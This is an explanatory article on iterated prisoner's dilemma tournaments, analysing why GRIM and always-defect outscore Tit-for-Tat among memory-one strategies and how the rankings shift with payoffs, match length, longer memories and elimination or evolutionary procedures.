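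## Why do strategies that defect more often outscore Tit-for-Tat?

Eight of the 26 distinct memory-one strategies finish ahead of TFT, and all eight defect more often than it does. In the long run, TFT defects in 40% of its rounds, averaged over its 26 matches. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) defects in 46%, GRIM in 81% and ALLD in 100%.

Strategies that defect more often outscore TFT because many strategies in the field keep cooperating with a player who defects. TFT can't take advantage of them because it goes back to cooperating as soon as its opponent does.

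### How opponents respond to a permanent defector

Of the 32 codes, 12 end up always cooperating against ALLD, 12 end up always defecting, and 8 alternate between C and D.

The table gives the long-run average that ALLD, GRIM and TFT each earn from each of these groups.

| What the opponent ends up doing against ALLD | Codes | ALLD earns | GRIM earns | TFT earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 12 | 5 | 4 | 2.63 |
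| Always defects | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Alternates | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2.44 |

TFT scores higher than ALLD only against the codes that always defect on ALLD, some of which, including TFT itself, would cooperate with a player who cooperated. TFT earns 12 more points than ALLD against this group, but 28.5 fewer against the codes that always cooperate and 4.5 fewer against the alternating ones.

GRIM cooperates forever with eight of the 32 codes and defects forever against the other 24 after their first defection. Of those 24, nine then cooperate forever, nine defect forever and six alternate, the same proportions as among ALLD's opponents.

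ALLD outscores GRIM against the eight codes that GRIM cooperates with, 28 points to 24, but GRIM outscores ALLD against the other 24 codes, 72 points to 68. This is partly because GRIM opens with C, which matters against a code like D-CCCD that repeats its own last move when its opponent defects. D-CCCD opens with D against ALLD and keeps defecting, so ALLD earns 1 per round. Against GRIM, it also opens with D, but GRIM's opening C makes the first round DC, which D-CCCD answers with C. It then repeats C forever while GRIM defects, so GRIM earns 5 per round.

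If ALLC enters only once instead of four times, GRIM comes out ahead against the nice strategies too, by 15 points to 13.

### Tit-for-Tat never outscores its partner

TFT finishes every match either level with its partner or T − S = 5 points behind, because it defects either as often as the partner or one time fewer. It finishes behind if the partner defects in the last round and level otherwise.

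This holds for any partner, even one who remembers the whole match and knows the other player is using TFT. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, call a strategy "essentially unbeatable" if no opponent can ever lead it by more than the largest gap possible in a single round. They prove that TFT has this property in every symmetric game with two moves, including chicken, where the worst outcome for both players is that neither swerves.

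TFT can lose by an unlimited margin in some games with three moves. Duersch and colleagues give an example in which an opponent who plays moves A, B and C in rotation gains 8 points on TFT every three rounds.

The property holds in the prisoner's dilemma because the payoff gap in each round splits into a separate contribution from each player's move, T − S for a D and nothing for a C. TFT repeats its partner's moves one round late, so these contributions cancel except at the start and end of the match. Symmetric games in which the gap splits this way are called potential games. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) proves that a TFT player can force the two players' long-run average payoffs to be equal in these games and in no other symmetric games.

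TFT and its opponent score equally, so TFT gets half of a joint total that is at most 6 points per round and can never average more than 3. ALLD and GRIM can earn 5 per round from an opponent that doesn't punish defection.

TFT's strength is that it reaches steady cooperation with 11 of the 32 codes, three more than GRIM. The extra three, D-CCCC, D-CCCD and D-CCDC, start by defecting, but TFT brings them back to cooperation and then earns 3 per round from each. GRIM keeps defecting against them and earns 5.

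Several other strategies never lose on the long-run average either. Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, give the exact condition for a memory-one strategy. If the strategy doesn't use chance, the condition is that it answers both CD and DD with D. Seven of the 26 strategies behave this way, and they are spread widely over the ranking:

| Strategy | Rank among the 26 |
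|---|---|
| GRIM | 1 |
| ALLD | 3= |
| C-DDDD | 3= |
| TFT | 9 |
| C-DDCD | 11 |
| D-DDCD | 17 |
| Suspicious copycat (D-CDCD) | 18 |

WSLS loses heavily to ALLD, scoring 0.5 points per round to ALLD's 3, but it ranks seventh. Avoiding defeat in single matches is therefore a poor guide to the total score.

### Tit-for-Tat and GRIM against each opponent

The table compares the long-run average scores of TFT and GRIM against all 26 strategies. Every gap between them comes from their different moves after DC. The last column gives GRIM's total gain over TFT in each row.

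| Opponents | Number | TFT earns | GRIM earns | GRIM's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five nice strategies | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ALLD, C-DDDD, C-DCDD | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D-CDCD, D-DDCD, C-DDCD | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | −4.5 |
| C-DDCC, D-DDCC, D-CDCC | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | +1.5 |
| C-DDDC, D-DDDC, D-CDDC | 3 | 2 | 3 | +3 |
| D-CCCC, D-CCCD, D-CCDC | 3 | 3 | 5 | +6 |
| C-DCCC, C-DCCD, D-DCCC, D-DCCD | 4 | 2.67 | 5 | +9.33 |
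| C-DCDC, D-DCDC (the contrarians) | 2 | 2.25 | 5 | +5.5 |

TFT benefits from its forgiveness against only three opponents: the suspicious copycat, D-DDCD and C-DDCD. All three share TFT's last three letters, so they answer CD with D, DC with C and DD with D.

Over 200 rounds against the suspicious copycat, TFT alternates between 0 and 5 points and ends with 500. GRIM gets 0 in the first round and 5 in the second, when the copycat copies GRIM's opening C. From the third round on, both defect, and GRIM ends with 203.

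Forgiving lowers TFT's score against D-CCCC, which defects in the first round and cooperates in every later one. TFT punishes the defection once and then cooperates, so over 200 rounds it earns 0, then 5, then 3 in each remaining round, for a total of 599. GRIM defects from round 2 on and earns 5 each time, for a total of 995, while D-CCCC earns only 5.

GRIM's net gain over the 26 matches is 20.83 points. It loses 4.5 points against the three opponents that reward forgiveness and gains the same amount against the six that alternate when it defects. The whole lead therefore comes from the nine opponents in the last three rows, which cooperate with GRIM forever after it starts to defect. All nine play C after CD, meaning they cooperate again after cooperating with a defector.

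### How much does defecting explain?

In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting than by cooperating. Over a whole match, the player's score also depends on how often the partner cooperates, and defecting can make the partner cooperate less.

Among the 26 strategies, the suspicious copycat (D-CDCD) and the contrarian that opens with D (D-DCDC) both defect in 60% of their rounds, but the copycat averages 2.02 points and the contrarian 2.79. The contrarian scores higher because its partners cooperate more often. In the long run, the copycat cooperates exactly as often as its partners do, so its partners cooperate in only 40% of rounds. The contrarian plays the opposite of its partner's previous move, so its partners cooperate in 60%.

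Among the eight reactive strategies, the copycat also defects more often than TFT (56% of rounds versus 44%), but it averages a quarter of a point less because it does worse than TFT against other copiers.

GRIM cooperates for as long as its partner does, so a readiness to defect first can't explain its win. In this field, its partners also often cooperate after it stops. They cooperate in 65% of rounds, compared with 60% for TFT's partners and 50% for ALLD's.

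This runs against the usual argument for forgiveness, which is that it brings the other player back to cooperation. Cooperation does return in some matches, such as the one between TFT and D-CCCC, but D-CCCC and the other eight opponents that give GRIM its lead would have cooperated even without forgiveness.

### Should every strategy count equally?

Many people object that a tournament of every memory-one strategy gives senseless strategies the same weight as sensible ones. A commenter on Ferguson's post pointed out that humans had devised Axelrod's entries, and doubted that results from an exhaustive list would apply to social life in the way people want to apply Axelrod's.

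A participant in *Games between State Machines*, an online discussion of Wolfram's results, objects that the field is skewed by many two-state machines that switch back and forth between C and D without "trying" to win. Against a machine that alternates whatever the other player does, constant defection earns T and P in turn. TFT ends up alternating too and earns T and S, which is always worse. Under the standard payoffs, constant defection averages 3 points per round and TFT averages 2.5.

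The objection is right about where the scores come from. The case against TFT in the full field depends heavily on opponents that cooperate after cooperating with a defector. Limiting the field to the 15 strategies that answer CD with D removes ALLC, C-DCDD and the nine opponents that give GRIM its lead. TFT and GRIM then tie for first place with an average of 2.33. C-CDCC is next with 2.24, WSLS has 2.14, and ALLD falls to 2.07.

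It is less clear that anyone can identify the senseless strategies in advance. The participant who complained about the alternating machines added that working out which machines are irrational is a challenge. A ban on strategies that answer CD with C would remove D-DCDC, the contrarian that opens with D, although it finishes sixth among the 26, three places above TFT. It would also remove ALLC, which is not an exotic strategy. The 15 that remain would still include two that alternate regardless of what the opponent does.

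Those who enumerate strategies reply that hand-picking a field is also a choice, usually one that nobody has justified. Hoffmann (2000), in *Twenty Years on*, a review of the research that followed Axelrod's tournaments, notes that Axelrod's field reflected no systematic criterion. Hoffmann describes how researchers have addressed this problem, either by letting new strategies arise during a simulation or by drawing strategies from a whole class, at random or exhaustively.

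Mathieu and Delahaye prefer the exhaustive approach because a complete class contains a wide variety of behaviour without anyone selecting it. They hypothesize that a strategy that does well in a large class will be robust elsewhere. Kretz makes the more limited claim that such a tournament is valuable because it covers a complete class, and says that it does not model any particular real situation.

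The average over 26 strategies measures how well a player would do against an opponent drawn from the list at random. Most readers of Axelrod want to know how well the player would do against the people or programs they are likely to meet. The average doesn't measure that, and Axelrod's tournaments did so only to the extent that his entrants resembled those opponents.

Exploitable opponents can also enter a field for reasons other than enumeration. Binmore argues that we should not expect evolution to produce nice strategies if a small but steady supply of "suckers worth exploiting" enters the population. Axelrod included an unresponsive program, RANDOM, in his first tournament. In the scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint from that tournament, TFT earned 441 points in its 200 rounds against RANDOM, while GRIM earned 598. This is the opposite of what another reader of Ferguson's post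 suggested, which was that random players of this kind favour TFT.

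## Does the ranking hold for other payoffs, match lengths and longer memories?

GRIM outscores TFT in a round robin of all memory-one strategies for any payoffs with T > R > P > S, but ALLD or WSLS ranks above GRIM under some payoffs. TFT can come first if only the eight reactive strategies play. When strategies can remember more than one round, new rules take the lead, and most of them defect nearly all the time.

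### GRIM's lead over Tit-for-Tat

Every strategy in a round robin plays the same number of rounds. Adding a constant to all four payoffs therefore raises every total equally, and multiplying them all by a positive number stretches every difference equally. Kretz uses this to fix S at 0 in all his tournaments. The ranking depends only on the relative sizes of three gaps:

- T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator
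- R − P, the gain to each player when both cooperate instead of both defecting
- P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector

At the standard payoffs the gaps are 2, 2 and 1.

Over the 32 codes, GRIM's long-run total is 8R + 12T + 12P. Collecting the terms in TFT's total gives 77R/6 + 35T/6 + 35S/6 + 15P/2. GRIM's lead is the difference, which can be written as

4(R−P)/3 + 37(T−R)/6 + 35(P−S)/6.

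All three gaps are positive in any prisoner's dilemma, so GRIM always leads. At the standard payoffs the three terms are 2.67, 12.33 and 5.83, which add up to 20.83. The lead is the same among the 26 distinct strategies and without self-play, because GRIM and TFT both earn R from ALLC, P from ALLD and R from their own copies.

GRIM does not beat every other strategy so reliably. Among the 26, WSLS outscores it when

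2(R−P) > 27(T−R) + 26(P−S).

With T=31, R=30, P=1 and S=0, WSLS totals 531.8 and GRIM 531. At these payoffs, a player's own move hardly affects its score in a round, so its total depends almost entirely on how often its partner cooperates. WSLS's partners cooperate in 66.7% of rounds and GRIM's in 65.4%. That small advantage matters only when T is very close to R and P very close to S, which is far from the standard payoffs.

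### When always defecting beats GRIM

In the round robin of all 32 codes, GRIM ranks above ALLD when 2R > T + P. This is the same as R − P > T − R, meaning that the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection must exceed the gain from defecting against a cooperator. The condition changes with the set of strategies in the tournament, and writing it in terms of these two gains makes the different versions easy to compare.

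| Field | GRIM beats ALLD in the long run when |
|---|---|
| 32 codes | R − P > T − R |
| 32 codes, no self-play | 3(R − P) > 4(T − R) |
| 26 strategies | 4(R − P) > T − R |
| 26 strategies, no self-play | 3(R − P) > T − R |

Removing the duplicates helps GRIM far more than removing self-play hurts it. When all 32 codes enter, GRIM beats ALLD under only four of the 17 payoff sets Kretz tried. If each distinct strategy entered once, GRIM would beat ALLD under 16 and tie under the other (T=7, R=3, P=2, S=0).

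Kretz chose the 17 payoff sets to cover the possible combinations of two relations, whether T + S equals R + P and whether 2R exceeds T + S, and some finer distinctions. For each combination he took the smallest whole numbers that fit. He found that the two relations do not predict which strategy gets the highest total. For example, 3-2-1-0 and 4-3-1-0 (in the order T, R, P, S) satisfy both, but ALLD has the highest total under the first and GRIM under the second.

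For the 32 codes, comparing R − P with T − R does predict his winners. GRIM wins the four payoff sets where R − P is larger (4-3-1-0, 5-4-2-0, 6-5-2-0 and 6-5-3-0), and ALLD wins the ten where T − R is larger. The gaps are equal in the other three sets, including the standard payoffs, and ALLD wins those because of its score in the opening rounds.

This rule would not cover every payoff set, because a third strategy can beat both GRIM and ALLD. With payoffs of 7-4-1-0, GRIM and ALLD each total 128 over the 32 codes, while D-DDDC, which opens with D and cooperates only after mutual defection, totals 128.67. But among the 26 distinct strategies, GRIM finishes ahead of D-DDDC whatever the payoffs.

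Kretz advises anyone who uses the game as a model of a real situation to check whether the conclusions hold under different payoffs, since nothing fixes the payoffs exactly in such situations. The claim that ALLD or GRIM comes first clearly needs this check, but the claim that GRIM outscores TFT does not.

### Payoffs that put Tit-for-Tat first

When only the eight reactive strategies play, TFT doesn't have to face GRIM. Their long-run totals, with self-play, are:

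| Strategy | Total over the eight |
|---|---|
| ALLD and C-DDDD | 4T + 4P |
| Contrarian opening with D (D-DCDC) | 3.5T + R + P + 2.5S |
| TFT | T + 3.5R + 2.5P + S |
| Suspicious copycat (D-CDCD) | T + 2.5R + 3.5P + S |
| Contrarian opening with C (C-DCDC) | 2.5T + R + P + 3.5S |
| ALLC and D-CCCC | 4R + 4S |

TFT always beats the suspicious copycat, by R − P, and it always beats the two unconditional cooperators. Subtracting the other rows gives the two conditions that matter. TFT beats ALLD when

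R − P > 6(T−R) + 2(P−S),

and it beats the contrarian that opens with D when

3(P−S) > 5(T−R).

If TFT meets both, it also beats the other contrarian, which always scores less than its D-opening twin.

The loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, has to be large enough to hold down the score of the contrarian, which often does so, but a larger P − S also makes it harder for TFT to beat ALLD. Together, the conditions require R − P to be more than 9⅓ times T − R. At the standard payoffs, R − P and T − R are equal.

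For example, the payoffs T=13, R=12, P=1 and S=−1 narrowly meet both conditions. The gaps are T−R=1, R−P=11 and P−S=2, so the first condition requires 11 > 10 and the second 6 > 5. TFT totals 56.5, or 7.06 per match, while ALLD, C-DDDD and the D-opening contrarian each total 56.

Kretz found that ALLD ranked first among the eight strategies under all 17 of his payoff sets. His method could hardly have found an exception, because using small whole numbers keeps the gaps between payoffs similar in size, and R − P is never more than three times T − R.

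TFT's narrow win also depends on playing its own copy. Without self-play TFT loses a match worth R and ALLD loses one worth only P. ALLD then leads TFT by

3(T−R) + (R−P)/2 + (P−S),

which is positive in every prisoner's dilemma. No payoffs can put TFT ahead of ALLD in that version.

Adding the other memory-one strategies also ends TFT's lead. At the same payoffs of 13, 12, 1 and −1, GRIM averages 8.65 among the 26 distinct strategies, TFT 7.40 and ALLD 7.00. In this full field, TFT outscores ALLD whenever 16(R−P) exceeds 43(T−R) + 35(P−S), as it does at these payoffs.

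### How long a match has to be

In the first two rounds, ALLD gains 24(T + P − R − S) points on GRIM across the 32 codes. From round 3 on, GRIM gains 4(2R − T − P) points on ALLD per round, or falls further behind if that number is negative. If it is positive, dividing the first number by the second gives the number of rounds after round 2 that GRIM needs to catch up.

The table shows this calculation for the four sets of payoffs under which GRIM wins, and the round in which Kretz's results stopped changing. He recorded both the highest total and the strategies that survived when low scorers dropped out, so his round can be later than the one in which GRIM passes ALLD but should never be earlier.

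| T, R, P, S | GRIM passes ALLD | Kretz's results settle | GRIM passes ALLD, no self-play | Kretz's results settle, no self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | round 15 | 66 | round 29 | 29 |
| 5, 4, 2, 0 | round 21 | 21 | round 41 | 42 |
| 6, 5, 2, 0 | round 12 | 18 | round 18 | 18 |
| 6, 5, 3, 0 | round 27 | 27 | round 53 | 53 |

In shorter matches ALLD outscores GRIM even under these payoffs. Without self-play, GRIM needs longer matches to win, because it no longer plays itself, a match in which it scores R every round. Leaving out self-play doesn't change which strategy has the highest total under any of the 17 payoff sets.

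Wolfram found the same pattern with his 22 two-state machines, where GRIM takes the lead only after 13 steps. The payoffs that fit his scores are equally spaced, so they give the same ranking as 3-2-1-0. On that scale, GRIM is 33 points behind ALLD after two rounds. It gains 5 points on ALLD in round 3 and 3 points in every later round, which puts it ahead in round 13.

All these matches are shorter than the typical match in Axelrod's tournaments. For memory-one strategies, match length affects the ranking mainly when players expect to meet only a few dozen times. For strategies with longer memories, the ranking stops changing only in much longer matches.

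### Two and three remembered moves

A player with a longer memory can treat an isolated defection differently from a repeated one. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row. Kretz ran four complete classes of longer-memory strategies. These strategies need separate instructions for their first rounds, before they have enough moves to remember, so the number of codes grows quickly.

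The table gives the strategy with the highest total when all codes play each other and themselves.

| What a strategy remembers | Codes | Highest total at the standard payoffs | Winners under all 17 sets of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last two moves | 128 | Opens with C, copies once, then cooperates only after C followed by D | This rule in 10, the same rule opening with D, D in 4, ALLD in 3 |
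| Own last move and opponent's last two | 8,192 | Opens with D, D, then cooperates only if it has just defected and the opponent has defected twice | This rule in 15, a softer version of GRIM in 2 |
| Own last two moves and opponent's last | 8,192 | Defects forever from round 4 at the latest | This rule in all 17 |
| Opponent's last three moves | 32,768 | Opens with D, D, D, then cooperates only after D, D, D or C, C, D | This rule in 2, rules that cooperate only after C, D, D in 15 |

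TFT belongs to all four classes and never has the highest total, under any of the payoffs.

ALLD mostly loses its lead once strategies remember two of the opponent's moves, but the strategies that replace it are still far from cooperative. The winner among the 128 codes cooperates only when the opponent has just switched from C to D, so it defects against anyone who steadily cooperates or steadily defects.

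Against TFT, both players cooperate in the first two rounds, and then the winner starts to defect. When TFT retaliates, the winner has seen C followed by D, so it cooperates once. TFT responds with C a round later, when the winner is already defecting again. The match settles into a cycle of DC, DD and CD, with the winner's move written first, and each player averages 2 points per round. By cooperating in one round out of three, the winner gets twice the 1 point per round that ALLD would get from TFT, while TFT gets a point less than it would from a steady cooperator.

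Kretz found this behaviour even more often among strategies that remember three moves. He named the rule Mephisto, after the devil in Goethe's *Faust*, who is careful never to break with God entirely. The rule cooperates when the opponent's oldest remembered move is a C and every later one is a D, which is its last chance to respond before that C drops out of its memory.

The winner that remembers two of its own moves works differently. It opens with D and, if the opponent opened with C, defects for the rest of the match. If the opponent also opened with D, it plays C in round 2, plays C again in round 3 if the opponent defected in round 2, and then defects forever. In the long run it behaves exactly like ALLD. Its early cooperation raises its score against strategies such as D-CCCD for the same reason that GRIM's opening C does. It leads them to cooperate, and they keep cooperating after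 the defections start.

The softer GRIM cooperates in the first two rounds and then cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so it ignores a defection in the first round. It had the highest total under 6-5-2-0 and 6-5-3-0, two of the payoff sets that favour GRIM among the memory-one strategies.

### How far to trust the long-memory results

Self-play matters less as memory grows. Among the 128 codes, leaving it out changes the highest scorer under three of the 17 sets of payoffs, and in each case the new winner differs from the old one only in its first two moves. In the two classes of 8,192, leaving it out has almost no effect. Kretz suggests that a strategy in a large class meets others so similar to it that playing them is like playing itself.

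Match length matters more with longer memories. At the standard payoffs, the results settled by round 8 with the 32 codes, by round 215 with the 128 codes and by round 678 with three remembered moves. They took longer to settle under other payoffs. With three remembered moves, some results settled only after more than 20,000 rounds, and under some payoffs they still had not settled after 30,000. Several times, the results appeared final and then changed.

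Kretz calls the three-move results preliminary, especially those that settled late. He also worried about numerical errors. The program finds which strategies fall below the average by dividing one very large number by another, and a rounding error could eliminate a strategy that scored exactly the average. A total could also grow too large for the program to store. He saw no direct sign of either problem but could not rule them out. Rounding affects which strategies survive elimination, not which totals are highest, and the results for the standard payoffs settled early, so the winner listed for them is among the more reliable three-move results.

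Neither Kretz nor Mathieu and Delahaye ran the complete class of strategies that remember both players' last two moves. Mathieu and Delahaye count 262,144 codes in it, so running them all against each other would take more than 34 billion matches. Kretz counts 2,097,152 because he lets the second move depend on the first round, while they fix it in advance.

### Machines with more states

Another way to extend memory is to add states to the machine that plays the strategy. A three-state machine can retain information for any number of rounds because, like GRIM, it can enter a state and never leave. Three-state machines therefore form a different class from strategies that use only the last two or three moves, although the classes overlap. Tit-for-two-tats, for instance, belongs to both.

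Wolfram played his 956 distinct three-state machines against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The order of the leading machines emerged only after more than 500 steps. He explains that each pair of machines repeats its own cycle, and averaging over hundreds of cycles of different lengths makes the scores fluctuate for a long time.

He also played machines of different sizes against each other. On the payoffs that fit his scores, steady mutual cooperation earns −1 per round.

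| Machines competing | Opponents | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 states | 2 states | −0.87 (GRIM) |
| 2 states | 3 states | −0.97 (GRIM) |
| 3 states | 3 states | −0.885 |
| 3 states | 2 states | −0.80 |
| 4 states | 2 states | −0.77 |
| 10 states | 2 states | −0.73 |

GRIM is still the best two-state machine when its opponents have three states, although its advantage over steady cooperation almost disappears. Extra states help most against simpler opponents, and the gains shrink as machines grow. The best four-state machine behaves like the best three-state machine against all but two of the 22 opponents. Wolfram found the ten-state machine by making 1,000 random changes in turn, so a better one may exist. His general explanation is that a larger machine has room for separate routines for different opponents, which works as long as there aren't too many opponents.

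### Adding chosen strategies to the 32 codes

Most of these classes contain many strategies that nobody would choose to play. A short 2015 paper by Mathieu and Delahaye lists total scores for the 32 memory-one codes playing alongside 21 hand-picked strategies, some of which use the whole history of the match. Seventeen of the 21 were well known, and the other four came from the researchers' own experiments with larger classes. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs.

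The softer GRIM came first with 152,873 points, or 2.88 per round. GRIM and its duplicate among the 32 codes tied for third with 148,934. WSLS was eighth with 132,712, and neither ALLD nor TFT reached the top eight.

The researchers also ran the 21 chosen strategies on their own, so the totals can be split between the two groups of opponents. GRIM earns 95,928 of its points against the 32 codes and the remaining 53,006 against the chosen 21.

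| Strategy | Points from the 32 codes | Points from the 21 chosen strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Softer GRIM | 93,892 | 58,981 |
| GRIM | 95,928 | 53,006 |
| TFT | about 75,200 | 55,666 |

When all 32 memory-one codes play, GRIM finishes more than 20,000 points ahead of TFT and about 2,000 ahead of the softer GRIM, which overlooks a single early defection. Against the 21 strategies that researchers had picked, GRIM finishes 2,660 points behind TFT and almost 6,000 behind the softer GRIM.

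## What happens when the low scorers drop out?

When all 32 codes play at the standard payoffs, ALLD has the highest total. If the low scorers then drop out and only points earned against the remaining codes count, GRIM and TFT finish tied for first. ALLD gets its high total from opponents that keep cooperating with it, and most of those opponents are among the first to drop out.

TFT gains from this kind of elimination, but not in every field. When only the eight reactive strategies play, it misses the first cut by one point.

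### Elimination and evolution

Kretz removes every strategy whose total is below the average of those still in the tournament. He then adds up the survivors' points from their matches with each other and cuts again, until one strategy is left or all the remaining ones tie. No match needs replaying, because strategies without randomness would make the same moves again. Ferguson removes only the lowest scorer each time.

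In an evolutionary competition, strategies grow or shrink gradually. Mathieu and Delahaye start with the same number of players for each strategy, for example 100, and hold a round robin. The next generation has the same total number of players. A strategy with share x of the population, whose players average f points, gets a new share of x × f / m, where m is the average score of the whole population. A strategy that scores 10% above average therefore grows by 10%. Kretz points out that his cuts are a crude version of this, in which a strategy's number of players can only be 0 or 1.

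### One point short among the eight reactive strategies

At the standard payoffs, TFT's long-run score among the eight reactive strategies equals the field average of 18 points per round, summed over the eight matches. Whether it survives therefore depends on the opening rounds.

When the match length is a multiple of four, TFT completes all its cycles, and only three opponents make its total differ from 18 per round:

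| Opponent | TFT's opening rounds | What the cycle would have paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C-DDDD | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | +1 |
| D-CCCC | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | −1 |

After 200 rounds, TFT has 3,599 points and the average is 3,600, so the first cut removes TFT. At other match lengths, it scores five to seven points below the average.

The cut leaves ALLD, C-DDDD and D-DCDC, the contrarian that opens with D. ALLD and C-DDDD both exploit the contrarian, which is eliminated next. ALLD then beats C-DDDD because C-DDDD cooperates in the first round.

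With one more point, TFT would have won. Among four survivors, ALLD and C-DDDD would earn 8 points per round each, TFT 7.25 and the contrarian 4.25. The average is 6.875, so only the contrarian would drop out. TFT would then earn 5 points per round, 3 of them from playing its own copy, and the two defectors would earn 3 each.

TFT survives the first cut in long matches when 3R + P is greater than 2(T + S). TFT wins the elimination under the eight of Kretz's 17 payoff sets that meet this condition, and ALLD wins under the other nine. Kretz describes the eight as the sets in which T − R is no larger than P − S, which fits the payoffs he tried but is too narrow as a general rule. With payoffs of 6-4-1-0, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1, yet TFT survives the first cut and wins.

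Much of this depends on self-play. When strategies don't play their own copies, TFT doesn't win alone under any of the 17 payoff sets. Its best result is a tie for first with the suspicious copycat, under 5-4-2-0 and 6-5-2-0.

### Three cuts among the 32 codes

TFT is safer when all 32 codes enter, because its average of 2.35 is clearly above the field's 2.25. The table shows how four strategies fare under Kretz's procedure at the standard payoffs, using long-run averages per match.

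| Codes left | Field average | GRIM | ALLD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.35 | 2.56 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 1.16 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.57 | out |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | out | 3.00 | out |

(The two alternating strategies land exactly on the average when the match has an even number of rounds, and the rule keeps them. That makes 16 survivors after the first cut.)

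The first cut removes ten of the 12 codes that end up always cooperating with ALLD. ALLD still comes joint second among the 16 codes left, partly because it exploits the other two, D-DCDC and D-CCDC. The second cut removes both. ALLD then meets only GRIM, TFT and permanent defectors, and earns 1 point per round from each. The third cut removes it.

WSLS drops out in the second cut even though it started above TFT. Five of the 16 codes always defect, four of them copies of ALLD, and WSLS earns only half a point per round from each, while TFT earns a full point. C-CDCC averages 2.19 in the full field and drops out in the first cut.

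Other payoffs give similar winners. GRIM wins or shares the win under 16 of the 17 payoff sets, and TFT does so under 14. The two share the win under 13 sets, and in two of those WSLS and C-CDCC share it as well. ALLD never wins the elimination, although it has the highest total in the full round robin under 13 sets.

Without self-play, GRIM and TFT win together under the 11 payoff sets that satisfy 2R > T + S. ALLD wins or shares the win under the other six, though under one of them only at some match lengths. Kretz concludes that even for fixed payoffs nobody can say in general whether cooperating is a good idea, because the answer depends on which kind of result decides the winner.

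### Elimination with longer memories

TFT never has the highest total in Kretz's longer-memory classes, but it often survives elimination there. The table covers tournaments with self-play.

| What a strategy remembers | Codes | Winner at the standard payoffs | Sets of payoffs (of 17) under which TFT wins or shares the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move | 8 | ALLD | 8 |
| Both players' last moves | 32 | GRIM and TFT | 14 |
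| Opponent's last two moves | 128 | A mostly defecting rule | 6 |
| Own last move and opponent's last two | 8,192 | 23 joint winners, including TFT | 11 |
| Own last two moves and opponent's last | 8,192 | 12 joint winners, not including TFT | 4 |

The last survivor among the 128 codes plays like the highest scorer in that class, except that it opens with D and always plays C in round 2. Two copies of it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 2 points per round, so elimination doesn't always end in steady cooperation.

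In the last row TFT itself drops out, but a close relative survives. It cooperates in the first two rounds and then plays TFT.

### Ferguson's final four

Ferguson started with the 26 distinct strategies and removed low scorers until four were left. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and strategies also played against themselves. He calls the process quite chaotic, because removing one strategy could change the ranks of many others. Only GRIM stayed consistently at the top. The final four were GRIM, TFT, WSLS and C-CDCC.

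All four remaining strategies are nice, so they cooperate in every round with each other and with their own copies. Each scores 600 points in each of its four matches, or 2,400 in total. The procedure could not have gone further because all four are tied.

The fifth nice strategy, ALLC, must have dropped out while exploiters were still playing, or it would have tied with the other four. Those four can survive an exploiter because they all defect after CD. If ALLD joined them, it would average 1.8 points, earning 3 against each of WSLS and C-CDCC, which keep returning to cooperation, and 1 against each of GRIM, TFT and its own copy. GRIM and TFT would average 2.6, and WSLS and C-CDCC 2.5.

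This tie means the final four can't be ranked by their play against each other. It also limits what elimination can show about forgiveness, because nice strategies never defect against each other.

### Evolution among complete sets

Mathieu and Delahaye found GRIM, TFT and WSLS efficient in their evolutionary competition among the 32 codes, while ALLD declined. When they added 17 well-known strategies, ALLD ranked high in the round robin but was not in the top ten after evolution.

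ALLD depends on exploiting strategies that play badly, such as those that ignore the opponent's moves. Once these are gone, ALLD cannot score enough to survive. To succeed in the end, a strategy must score well against others that also score well.

TFT has more trouble against strategies with longer memories. Mathieu and Delahaye added it to the 1,024 strategies that use their own last move and the opponent's last two, and it finished 13th. The softer GRIM finished second when they added it instead. A mixture of the two, which plays TFT until the opponent defects twice in a row and then defects forever, finished first in its own trial. They conclude that TFT is not severe enough and GRIM is a little too severe.

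When each side started with 10,000 players, ALLD quickly disappeared against each of ten better strategies, including TFT and GRIM. It survived only when the other group had fewer than about 75 players.

That threshold probably comes from counting whole players. In matches of 1,000 rounds, six TFT players among 10,000 ALLD players already score more than ALLD, because each earns about 3,000 points against another TFT player and only 1 point less than ALLD against each defector. But a group of 60 would gain only about two-thirds of a player per generation, so rounding down would keep it at 60 forever, while a group of 75 gains about one player per generation and can grow.

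### Do exploiters fade when their victims are gone?

Axelrod expected exploiters to fade in general. According to Binmore, he argued that the strategies that opened by defecting did well in his 1987 evolutionary runs only because there were suckers to exploit, and that in longer runs they would have eliminated the suckers and then declined.

Binmore accepts the argument for a population of ALLC, ALLD and TFT to which no new strategies are added. In the long run, ALLD earns an average of 5 per round from ALLC and 1 from TFT or another ALLD player, while TFT earns 3 from ALLC or another TFT player and 1 from ALLD. ALLD therefore outscores TFT only while ALLC players outnumber TFT players. As long as any ALLD players remain, ALLC scores less than TFT, so TFT players must eventually outnumber ALLC players, and ALLD then declines for good.

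Binmore objects that this reasoning fails for a different exploiter, which he calls Tat-for-Tit. This strategy is D-CDDC, the version of WSLS that opens with D. It keeps defecting against a player who cooperates, so it earns 5 per round from ALLC. If both players defect, it cooperates in the next round. Two Tat-for-Tit players therefore defect in round 1 and cooperate from round 2 on, so they average 3.

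For each exploiter, the population below starts with 80% ALLC, 10% TFT and 10% of the exploiter. Each strategy's share grows in proportion to its long-run average score.

| Generation | Exploiter's share if it is ALLD | Exploiter's share if it is Tat-for-Tit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 53% | 71% |
| 8 | 77% | 94% |
| 11 | 91% | 98% |
| 19 | 50% | over 99% |
| 24 | 1% | over 99% |

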